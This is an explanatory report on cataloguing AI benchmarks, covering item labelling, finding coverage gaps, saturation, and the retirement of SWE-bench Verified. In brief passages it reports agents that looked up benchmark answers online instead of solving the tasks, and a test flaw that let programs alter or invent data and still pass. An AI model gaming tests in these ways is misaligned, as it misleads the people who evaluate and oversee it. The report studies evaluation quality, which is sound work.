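In one test, researchers continued training a model on more text, and its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.1. When they examined the output constraints, they found that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training program had stopped teaching it to produce the marker that ends a text. The lower score was therefore not good evidence of weaker reasoning. Once they fixed this problem, the score rose to 66.4, higher than before the extra training, without any change to the training data.

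Another model really was weak at mathematics. Labels for the operations needed to solve each problem showed which combinations it failed on, such as keeping track of constraints while counting. Li and colleagues trained the model on examples with those combinations. With 128 attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 6.7% to 26.7% on the 2025 exam of AIME, a mathematics competition, and from zero to 26.7% on the 2026 exam. The size of the gain is uncertain because 26.7% is only eight of the 30 problems on each exam.

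### BenchBrowser: searching instead of labelling

Any fixed set of labels will lack some distinction that a user needs. BenchHub can't separate haikus from other poems unless someone has added a haiku category. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets users search about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites by describing what they want to test in their own words.

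A search has three stages. Suppose a user types "working out the season from a date":

1. GPT-5-mini writes three sample questions on the subject in different formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank.
2. Another model converts the samples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program finds the stored items with the most similar numbers.
3. GPT-5-mini removes items that are clearly off the subject.

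The sample questions help because benchmark items rarely include the name of the skill they test. The Rob question, for example, contains neither "temporal" nor "reasoning". A search takes about five seconds on average.

Diddee and colleagues measured how many of the top 20 results were at least partly relevant, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| What the user describes | Keyword search | Search with the user's own words | Search with sample questions |
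|---|---|---|---|
| A topic, such as law | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| A skill, such as creative writing | 65% | 77% | 84% |
| An application, such as winter gardening tips | 32% | 57% | 56% |

Sample questions improved the results for topics and skills but not for applications, perhaps because benchmarks contain few items about such specific uses.

GPT-5-mini wrote the samples, filtered the results and graded them, so the researchers also asked ten people who work with language technology to rate results for 71 uses. They scored each item 1 if it was relevant, 0.5 if it was partly relevant and 0 otherwise. For about 20 new uses suggested by practitioners, the human ratings averaged 0.70 and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.67. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the human ratings averaged 0.58 and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.88, so the model rated these results far too highly. Diddee and colleagues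 attribute this to a few descriptions that were too broad for the specialised benchmarks they were meant to match.

The human raters didn't agree closely with each other either (kappa between 0.10 and 0.29). Most disagreements were over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant. For topics, they rated almost everything relevant, which can produce a low kappa even when raters usually agree.

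Benchmarks can cover a familiar capability unevenly. When Diddee and colleagues searched for items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were fully relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A company that uses Go would learn very little from a high "coding" score on these benchmarks.

A set of relevant items isn't necessarily equivalent to a dedicated test. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on dedicated benchmarks and again on the items that BenchBrowser had found for the same uses. Some rankings held up, but others partly reversed. For questions about Hinduism, models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test of religious knowledge ranked close to last on items from HellaSwag. Those items covered the same subject, but they ask for the best continuation of a text, which is a different format and tests a different skill.

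### Cost, stability and the choice of model

The approaches differ most in when the work happens:

| | ADeLe | BenchHub | BenchBrowser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each new item | 18 requests to GPT-4o | Labelling by a small open model | Conversion into numbers |
| Work for each new question from a user | Almost none | Almost none | Several requests to GPT-5-mini |
| What stays fixed | Rubrics and levels | Categories | Only the stored items |
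| Check on the model's judgement | Agreement of 0.86 with people | 87–99% accuracy | Close to human ratings for new uses, too generous for some others |

For a new benchmark of 1,000 items, ADeLe needs 18,000 requests, each with step-by-step reasoning. This is much more work than BenchHub's labelling but far less than human labelling, and evaluators can reuse the labels for every model. To get a model's ability profile, they must also run the model on the labelled items. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller set of 6,179 items that gives nearly the same profiles with just over a third of the work.

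ADeLe is the best suited to comparisons over several years, because its levels don't depend on which models or benchmarks are popular. Its weakness is the top of the scale, where "5+" covers everything from very hard to impossible. The researchers propose a second rubric to divide those items into levels 5 to 10. BenchBrowser is better for a question that nobody anticipated. But a small change in the user's wording can change the results, so the number of items it finds is a poor basis for tracking coverage over time.

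All three depend on the model that does the labelling or searching. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, an open model of similar strength, average agreement with people fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, and the labels predicted success about as well. With a much smaller Llama model, agreement fell to 0.74 and the predictions were moderately worse. Replacing BenchBrowser's judge with a Gemini model produced similar but not identical ratings (a correlation of about 0.8).

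A company can change or withdraw its model at any time, after which nobody can label new items in exactly the same way. Open models avoid this problem, and DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that they can be nearly as accurate. If a project switches models, it can first relabel a sample of old items and check whether the levels have shifted.

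## Finding what a set of benchmarks does not test

Evaluators can also use item labels, such as BenchHub's subjects or ADeLe's demand levels, to look for missing tests. In a gap analysis, researchers compare labelled material with a reference list of everything they want tested and count how much falls under each entry. An entry with little or nothing under it may be a coverage gap, meaning a capability or topic that the benchmarks test little or not at all.

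Suppose a set of benchmarks has 60 items labelled "reasoning". That seems adequate until somebody splits them by type:

| Reasoning type | Items |
|---|---|
| Temporal | 57 |
| Causal | 3 |
| Spatial | 0 |

Most of the items could resemble the Rob question, and none tests, for instance, whether a model can work out which way someone faces after two left turns. Having only three causal questions is nearly as bad as having none, because a model that can answer only half of all causal questions has a one in eight chance (0.5³) of getting all three right.

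The spatial gap shows up only because "spatial" is on the list. The result also depends on what researchers count and on who or what assigns the labels. Recent studies have made these choices very differently, counting research papers, activity inside a language model, or benchmark questions.

### Papers counted against a list of mental abilities

In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) took their reference list of abilities from cognitive science. They collected those that recur in psychology textbooks and dropped any with no counterpart in a language model, such as fine motor control. The final list has 14 domains, divided into 91 subskills.

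They then searched for these abilities in 31,505 papers from four AI conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Language models did the labelling:

1. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled every paper. A domain counted as "strong" if it was a central object of study and "weak" if it was only in the background.
2. If the three models largely agreed about a paper, a label stood when at least two of them had chosen it. This settled 22,922 papers.
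3. Claude Opus 4.8 decided the other 8,583 after receiving the paper and all three sets of labels.

About half of the papers (15,934) dealt with language models. The table gives the number with a strong label in the four most common domains and the six rarest:

| Domain | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Language (literal meaning) | 22.3% | 3,551 |
| Reasoning | 21.3% | 3,388 |
| Planning and decision-making | 13.5% | 2,149 |
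| Perception | 12.3% | 1,954 |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 1.8% | 281 |
| Emotion | 1.0% | 162 |
| Theory of mind | 0.7% | 114 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.6% | 100 |
| Cultural competence | 0.6% | 95 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.5% | 75 |

Two cognitive scientists independently labelled a sample of 50 papers, with a kappa of 0.70, which suggests that specialists can apply the list fairly consistently. Fang and colleagues give no separate figure for how often the language models' labels match the specialists'. The sample was also too small to check the rare domains. At the rates in the table, 50 papers about language models would include, on average, fewer than one on each of the bottom six domains.

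A well-covered domain can still have gaps. All 100 papers on moral reasoning dealt with moral judgement, but only 11 dealt with acting on it. In the median domain, 97.9% of the papers shared the same subskill. This is partly because the most common subskills are so broad. For example, "creative ideation capacity" applied to all 75 papers on creativity, and would probably fit any other paper on the subject.

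The list also leaves out temporal and spatial reasoning. Its five categories are deductive, inductive, probabilistic, causal, and analogical or relational. An evaluator who used it to sort the 60 items would have no category for the 57 temporal ones, and the results would not show that none of the items are spatial.

### Which abilities researchers study together

A set of tests can cover two abilities separately but never together. Fang and colleagues therefore counted the papers with strong labels in both domains of a pair. Common domains will often overlap by chance, so they also calculated lift, which compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected if the two labels were independent:

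lift = (papers on both × all papers) / (papers on A × papers on B)

Language and reasoning overlapped in 1,864 papers:

expected overlap = 3,551 × 3,388 / 15,934 ≈ 755

lift = 1,864 / 755 ≈ 2.47

Researchers therefore studied the two together about two and a half times as often as expected by chance. The highest lift, 30.84, was for theory of mind and social reasoning, which appeared together in 62 papers, compared with two expected by chance.

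That pair seems far more closely linked mostly because of rarity. In both pairs, slightly more than half of the papers on the rarer domain also covered the other one (1,864 of 3,388 and 62 of 114). Overlapping definitions probably also raise both figures. Inferring another person's perspective appears under both social reasoning and theory of mind, so a paper could get both labels for the same content. The language domain likewise includes logical relations such as contradiction.

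Finding gaps requires looking at pairs with low lift, which appear together in fewer papers than expected by chance. Language and planning overlapped in 446 papers, slightly fewer than the 479 expected (a lift of 0.93). But Fang and colleagues ranked only pairs with at least 20 joint papers by lift. This cutoff avoids unstable results and also removes the pairs that researchers have hardly ever studied together, which are the most likely gaps.

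The main limitation is that Fang and colleagues counted papers rather than tests. A paper counts whether it introduces a benchmark, trains a model or studies how a model works, and a benchmark with 10,000 items counts no more than one with 100. The 114 papers on theory of mind could include plenty of good tests. The results are therefore better evidence of what researchers focus on than of what nobody has tested. Research focus and test coverage may be related, since Fang and colleagues note that reasoning made up 18.5% of the phenomena in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, close to its 21.3% share of papers.

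### Concepts taken from inside a model

People can overlook things when they write a reference list, so Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take the list from a language model's internal activity instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, which they call concepts. Another language model writes a short description of each concept, based on the texts that activate it most.

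They then run a benchmark's items through the model and measure how strongly each concept responds. For one item, this is the average over its tokens, so that long items don't dominate:

activation on an item = total activation over its tokens / number of tokens

They add up these values over the whole benchmark and compare each concept with the average one:

coverage in a benchmark = concept's total activation / average total for all concepts

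A coverage of 1 is therefore average for that benchmark. Overall coverage is the mean across benchmarks, with zero for any benchmark in which the concept is inactive:

overall coverage = sum of coverage in each benchmark / number of benchmarks

A concept counts as missing if its overall coverage is below a threshold close to zero (given as e⁻⁵, or about 0.007).

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and bias. Bohacek and colleagues found 314 missing concepts, about 1% of the total, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Either could matter to a company that wants an assistant for its compliance department.

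The best-covered concepts are a reason to treat the ranking with caution. The ten best covered include "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams", although none of the ten benchmarks tests football. They also include a marker for the start of a new conversation, which reflects the layout of the text more than its subject.

Under the formula, a concept with a coverage of 50 in one benchmark and zero in the other nine would have an overall coverage of 5. It would look five times better covered than average, although nine of the ten benchmarks did not test it.

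Some of the missing concepts are just as implausible. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of DeepSeek-R1, "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" was listed as missing, even though two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist entirely of mathematics problems. With Llama's concepts, "Step-by-step mathematical explanations and calculations" was among the best covered in the same suite. A likely reason is that several concepts have similar descriptions but respond to different texts, so one can be inactive while its near-duplicate is very active. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the lists contain near-duplicates and low-quality concepts.

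A benchmark item can activate a concept without testing it. The Rob question might activate a concept about burials because it mentions a graveyard, but answering it doesn't require any knowledge of burials.

The scores were stable when Bohacek and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the items and repeated the analysis 100 times. The scores therefore don't depend on a few items, but the descriptions could still be wrong.

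### From missing concepts to confirmed gaps

Most concepts missing from a benchmark are irrelevant to it, as football is to a mathematics test. Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which of Llama's 45,199 concepts were relevant to each benchmark. The share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, to 34.5% for Vectara, a test of factual accuracy.

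The researchers also used a Gemini model to pick out missing concepts that seemed essential to a benchmark's purpose. For Social IQa, it chose "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". This shortens the list, but it adds another model's judgement, based on a short description that may itself be wrong.

The most convincing results are the ones Bohacek and colleagues checked against the questions. In MMLU, concepts for Cuba and for military conflict rarely occurred together, nor did concepts for historical events and the Middle East. This suggested that MMLU might have no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review found none on either subject.

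In SWE-bench, "compilation" and "computer security" were among the least covered concepts, and none of the twelve software projects behind the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool. The method is therefore useful for suggesting where to look for gaps, if someone then checks the suggestions. These successful examples don't show how many suggestions an evaluator would have to check to find one real gap.

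Taking the list from a model still leaves some blind spots. If the model has no concept for a subject, or the autoencoder has failed to separate it from others, the method can't identify that subject as missing from the benchmarks. This is a problem for anyone looking for tests of abilities that models don't yet have.

### Questions counted against the EU's list of risks

Regulators supply another kind of reference list. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks.

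They first had experts label 597 questions, then tested three language models on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and went on to label everything. A question could have several labels. These are some of the results:

| Category | Questions | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 106,680 | MMLU (83%) |
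| Discriminatory bias | 55,831 | BBQ (97%) |
| Unreliable performance | 36,058 | MMLU (77%) |
| Processing several media | 9,502 | MMLU (70%) |
| Using capabilities harmfully | 1,852 | Humanity's Last Exam (100%) |
| Long-term planning | 851 | BBH (67%) |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | MMLU (94%) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | MMLU (94%) |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
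| Copying or improving itself | 0 | None |
| Automating AI research | 0 | None |

Another table in the same paper has slightly different totals, such as 104,640 for hallucination, but shows the same pattern. Collusion and conflict, two propensities that involve several AI systems, also had no questions.

Several of the larger numbers are misleading. MMLU's questions are all text, so they can't test whether a model understands images or sound. Prandi and colleagues explain that many of them describe something visual, such as a diagram in a geometry problem. MMLU's 88,648 hallucination questions are mostly ordinary factual questions, where any wrong answer would count as a hallucination. Without the "several media" label, only 2,194 capability labels remain for the other 12 capabilities.

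The figure for harmful use is also doubtful. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, and Gemini labelled 1,852 of them as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It also gave 1,852 questions the hallucination label and 1,855 the unreliability label. Because the counts are nearly identical, Gemini may have attached the same three labels to most of the benchmark without distinguishing between questions.

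### How the choice of six benchmarks shaped the result

Prandi and colleagues started from 23 benchmarks that five leading AI companies had used. They kept those that seemed able to test something on the EU's list and left out tests of coding and mathematics. Five of the final six benchmarks came from the companies' documents. The researchers added the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer benchmark would match the list better.

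MMLU and BBQ together supply 89% of the questions, so the totals largely describe those two. Removing BBQ would change the picture of bias testing completely:

| | Bias questions | All questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 55,831 | 194,955 | 28.6% |
| Without BBQ | 1,629 | 136,463 | 1.2% |

To keep the large benchmarks from dominating, Prandi and colleagues also calculated each category's share within each benchmark and averaged the six results. This gave 61.6% for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliability and 17.2% for bias. But equal weights make small benchmarks more influential. Harmful use accounts for 74% of Humanity's Last Exam and none of the other five:

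(74.1% + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 ≈ 12.35%

A category with less than 1% of the questions thus averages more than 12%, entirely because of one optional benchmark with doubtful labels.

The low counts for dangerous capabilities also depend on which benchmarks were selected. The original 23 included a biosecurity test from SecureBio that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, but it isn't among the six. Including it would presumably have raised the total for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats above 17. SWE-bench, also on the original list, requires a model to change real software, which is arguably closer to automating AI research than anything in MMLU.

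Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would remain even with a reasonable number of labelling errors. That may be true of these six benchmarks, but the zeros are weaker evidence about public benchmarks in general. They acknowledge that they chose influential benchmarks rather than all that exist, and that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidentially. The paper does give good support for the narrower conclusion that, in 2025, a developer couldn't have shown that it had assessed the EU's systemic risks by reporting scores on these six.

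A wider catalogue can reveal different gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 core benchmarks in an area that Prandi and colleagues' selection left out. These benchmarks have gaps in their methods as well as in the risks they cover, and an evaluator who counted only topics would miss the gaps in methods. Only five of the 40 test agents in live systems or software containers, and only three are designed to measure underlying dispositions rather than particular actions or outcomes.

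Sokol and colleagues report a similar imbalance after mapping more than 130 benchmarks to published lists of risks. Many benchmarks covered bias, but few covered risks such as "the societal impact on jobs". They mention this in a single passage and don't give counts for each risk, so readers can't tell how large the gap is or which benchmarks were matched to which risks.

A benchmark can measure whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs. Job losses also depend on what employers and governments do, so researchers need employment data to measure them.

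### What counts as a real gap

An empty cell has four possible explanations. They call for different responses, so it is worth ruling out the cheaper ones before anybody writes new questions:

| Explanation | In the spatial example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test missing from the catalogue | A spatial benchmark exists, but nobody added it | Search other indexes and recent papers |
| Labelling failure | Some items need spatial reasoning but have another label | Read a sample of the items |
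| Irrelevant category | The system will never need spatial reasoning | Compare the list with the intended use |
| Real gap | People need the test, and it doesn't exist | Rule out the other three |

To check the catalogue, a reader needs to know how its benchmarks were chosen. *Harder Than the Task* gives explicit rules. It includes every benchmark in two public indexes, benchmark papers that six conferences singled out between 2023 and 2026, and any benchmark that at least two of five AI companies reported for their flagship models. Removing duplicates left 522 benchmarks. A reader can tell from these rules that an obscure benchmark may be missing, and can search for it.

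Labelling errors can make a cell look empty or full when it isn't. In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues had their labelling model treat a benchmark as an agent test by default if its name contained a word such as "Android", "agent" or "world". An agent test without such a word in its name would be less likely to get the right tag. Small errors matter most where the counts are small. If 5% of the 60 reasoning items were mislabelled, that would be three items, as many as in the whole causal category.

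False coverage may be harder to notice than a false gap, because people have less reason to investigate a category that already contains benchmarks. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 benchmarks by the work activities listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU and four are the same benchmark, MMMU, under different names. Multiple-choice exams can test a model's knowledge of care, but they are poor evidence that it can provide care.

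Reading a sample of items will catch common labelling errors but not rare ones. Suppose 10,000 items have no spatial label, and somebody reads 100 of them at random without finding a spatial question. They can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the items are spatial, but that could still be up to about 300 items. A keyword search also helps, as it did in the Cuban Missile Crisis example, because it can cover every item.

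Another problem with labelling benchmarks from their papers is that authors seldom write down what a benchmark lacks. *Harder Than the Task* examines organisational conditions of work, such as needing someone's approval or relying on information that a colleague holds. It found 235 cases in which a benchmark included such a condition, and checked whether the benchmark's paper described a mechanism for handling it, such as written rules. The paper described a mechanism in 84 cases and ruled one out in only 8. In the other 143, it didn't mention one, so whether the benchmark had a mechanism is unknown.

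Whether a category is relevant depends on what the reader needs the benchmarks for. In the financial-services study, 17 of O*NET's 41 work activities had no benchmarks, and all 17 were physical or managerial. The physical activities matter to a robotics company but not to a bank choosing a chatbot, while the managerial ones might matter to both.

Outside data can help evaluators decide which gaps are most serious. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with employment and spending across 1,016 US occupations. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) uses public health statistics in a similar way, and reports that health benchmarks neglect chronic disease, vulnerable patients and mental health crises. It also warns that other categories might have revealed other gaps.

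For a single benchmark, its makers' claims can determine what is relevant. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anything the scoring doesn't check is an evaluation gap if the task materials or the benchmark's stated claim require it. If only the wider job requires it, the omission is a scope boundary, and the makers just need to say where their claim ends.

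In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, the model must upload a file of user records. Six tests check, among other things, that the program runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the file's contents with the original. A program that uploaded invented records could therefore pass. Hua and colleagues count this as a gap because the instructions specify that particular file. They found that in 13 of the 25 public tasks of the same type, a model could alter data from the source and still pass every test.

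*Harder Than the Task* gives fairly strong evidence of a real gap. Many papers mention organisational conditions, but only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) include any of the six kinds in their tasks, environment or scoring. Of the 19 in which the model's task depends on the activities of other people or systems, only two involve colleagues in an organisation.

The overall results were similar across the indexes, conferences and companies, so the choice of catalogue probably doesn't explain the gap. Every positive label also needed a supporting quotation, which guards against false coverage, though papers may leave out features that the tasks contain. Tests of working with colleagues are clearly relevant to anyone who wants to use AI agents in an office, but someone who only wants a model to solve physics problems could reasonably do without them.

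## Choosing which tests to build or run next

Once evaluators have found a gap and confirmed that it is real, they still have to decide whether to fill it. The only available test might be so easy that every model passes. A sensible choice takes seven further kinds of information:

| Information | Why it matters | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Failure has to matter to somebody | The intended use of the system |
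| Headroom | Leading models must still get different scores | Recent scores and the number of items |
| Overlap | A test that ranks models as another one does adds little | Scores of the same models on both tests |
| Validity | The items must require the capability | Expert reviews and audits of items |
| Cost | Budgets are limited | Records of earlier runs |
| Exposure | Models may have seen the answers | Publication dates and contamination checks |
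| Status | A test may have known faults or no maintainer | Dated notices from makers and users |

Cost is often the hardest detail to find. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited disclosed it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per attempt. That average is a poor guide to the price of any one test because it covers tasks as different as coding and customer service.

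Narayanan also describes agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. An agent with web access can find answers during a test even if the answers were never in its training data. NIST has started testing models on data that developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

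### Which benchmarks lose their headroom

To study headroom, Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmark properties associated with saturation. Their 23 annotators recorded 14 properties, such as age, size, language and who wrote the items, for each of 60 text benchmarks. They took candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from highly cited papers. Benchmarks from the reports had to appear in at least five, so the sample favours popular tests.

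They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are also near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may separate again. To measure saturation, they compare the best score with the fifth-best:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

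The index is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The standard error depends on the number of items, but a few benchmarks are so large that they would dominate the results. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. The formula treats it as having 20 items, so the standard error is about 0.103:

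e^(−(0.04 / 0.103)²) ≈ 0.86

This counts as high saturation. With all 400 items, the standard error would be 0.023 and the index about 0.05, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues tried both versions on their 60 benchmarks. The benchmarks' order hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from very low to very high. A catalogue should therefore store the scores and the number of items as well as the label "saturated".

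With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The researchers had six hypotheses about the causes:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference (56 public, 4 private) |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | They were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert-curated tests were less saturated at similar ages; synthetic tests also had low saturation, but were recent |
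| Closed-ended tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | Older tests were somewhat more saturated; citations had no significant link once age was taken into account |
| Templated tests saturate faster | No significant difference |

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and number of items had the most consistent effects when the researchers analysed the properties together.

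The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because adding items lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. The result for private tests is also weak, since a sample of four could easily miss a real benefit. The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% therefore get the same index as five tied at 95%.

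The joint analysis did not include topic or reasoning type, so the study can't show whether, for example, temporal tests last longer than causal ones. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to write larger or harder tests, refresh the items, report results by subskill, and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if every leading model scores near the ceiling of a valid test, the models have probably mastered the task.

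### SWE-bench Verified and the need for a dated status

SWE-bench Verified shows that a good choice of benchmark can quickly become a bad one. The benchmark gives the model a description of each software bug, but not the tests that check the model's fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and selected 500. It soon became a standard measure of coding ability.

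On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models' prior exposure to the benchmark.

Engineers looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require details that are missing from the problem description, such as a function called `get_annotation`. Others check for features beyond those in the description.

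Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so the room for improvement was probably much smaller than the apparent 19 points.

To check for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the record score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't report how much of that rise was due to exposure, but an effect of this size could hide any real progress.

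*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already criticised SWE-bench Verified for having too few test cases, which can let wrong solutions pass. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the *SWE-bench Verified* entry in its benchmark catalogue "Flawed".

A record of the benchmark's topic, format and size would look the same as in 2024. To warn users, it also needs a status entry such as this one:

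| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | No longer recommended |
| Date | February 23, 2026 |
| Source | OpenAI, which created this version |
| Purpose affected | Comparing the coding ability of leading models |
| Reasons | Faulty tests; exposure in training |
| Suggested replacement | The public part of SWE-bench Pro |

The date shows whether somebody chose the benchmark before or after the warning. The purpose matters because a team with a much weaker model might still learn something from the sound problems. The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also needs a status entry, since OpenAI calls it "not perfect" and found some exposure there too. The field for this information in the Evaluation Cards database is empty, which suggests that benchmark makers may not supply it themselves.

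### A choice among three invented tests

Suppose a delivery company wants a model that can reschedule missed deliveries and work out why they failed. It is choosing between five customised models that nobody else has tested. It already has the 60 reasoning items from the earlier example, and has $2,000 to run one more test. The three candidates, their scores and their prices are all invented:

| | TurnLeft | WhyLate | CalendarPlus |
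|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning type | Spatial | Causal | Temporal |
| Items the company already has | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Importance | Low: other software plans the routes | High: staff must prevent repeat failures | High: customers give dates and times |
| Number of items | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Best and fifth-best published scores | 97% and 96% | 74% and 55% | 88% and 80% |
| Overlap with the company's items | None | Little | Ranks models in almost the same order |
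| Validity | Experts reviewed the items | Experts reviewed the items | Experts reviewed the items |
| Cost for five models | $150 | $1,500 | $400 |
| Exposure | Answers public since 2022 | Answers private | Answers public since 2024 |
| Status | Abandoned in 2024 | Maintained, checked November 2026 | Maintained, checked November 2026 |

TurnLeft would fill the largest gap, but the company doesn't need spatial reasoning. The test is also nearly useless for comparing models, because only two questions separate the best published score from the fifth-best. CalendarPlus covers something important but would mostly repeat what the company already knows. WhyLate is the best choice, even though it costs ten times as much as TurnLeft and fills a smaller gap.

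Giving each row points and adding them up could lead to the wrong choice, because TurnLeft's low price and large gap might outweigh its lack of relevance. A safer method is to set minimum requirements for importance, headroom and validity, and compare prices only among the tests that meet them.

If the company had only $500, it could run WhyLate on 100 randomly chosen items. A difference as large as the published one (19 percentage points) would still be almost three standard errors, so the smaller test would probably detect it, but it could miss smaller differences between the company's models.

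If the model also had to direct staff around a warehouse, spatial reasoning would matter. But TurnLeft still couldn't separate good models from better ones, so the company would have to improve an existing test or commission a new one.

### Existing tests and new ones

NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) gives advice on choosing existing tests. NIST says the draft's opening section covers defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks. Setting objectives first matters because, if the delivery company began with a list of popular benchmarks, it might define its needs by whichever scores were available. NIST also cautions that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, though they may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

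NIST released AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announces a separate draft, SP 2400-801, on uplift, the help that AI gives people beyond what they already know.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that AI 800-2 neglects reliability. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of its tasks, while another has a 50% chance of completing each task. Both average 50%, but a company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs a test that has agents attempt each task several times.

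Advice on choosing existing tests only partly applies to building new ones. The guidance on automated evaluation described earlier, from the international network NAAIMES, explicitly leaves out how to build a test. A new test has no published scores, so its makers can't know its headroom or its overlap with other tests until they try it on several models. They also can't easily compare its results with earlier published results, but they can choose which capability it measures and keep the answers private.

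Sometimes changing a test's scoring is enough, and no new test is needed. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and attributes much of their saturation to pass/fail marking. On ALE-Bench, a programming test, contest scores separate the top ten models, but all ten tie when marked only on whether they beat the median human. In another test, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the marking had ignored. Hu recommends partial credit, with cost reported separately. Partial credit works only if the task produces something measurable, such as a program's speed, so it wouldn't help with the Rob question, which has one right answer.

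If a new agent benchmark is necessary, Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends four things:

- tasks with real business or industrial value
- domain experts who write the tasks or specify what they should contain
- a level of difficulty that suits the strongest current models
- results that help diagnose failures, as well as an average score

A catalogue could hold information relevant to each recommendation. Diagnosis, for example, requires labels on items or on the steps of a task. Akhtar and colleagues' results somewhat support using experts. But business value is too narrow a measure of importance for public bodies, which may need to test for dangers that no customer would pay to investigate.

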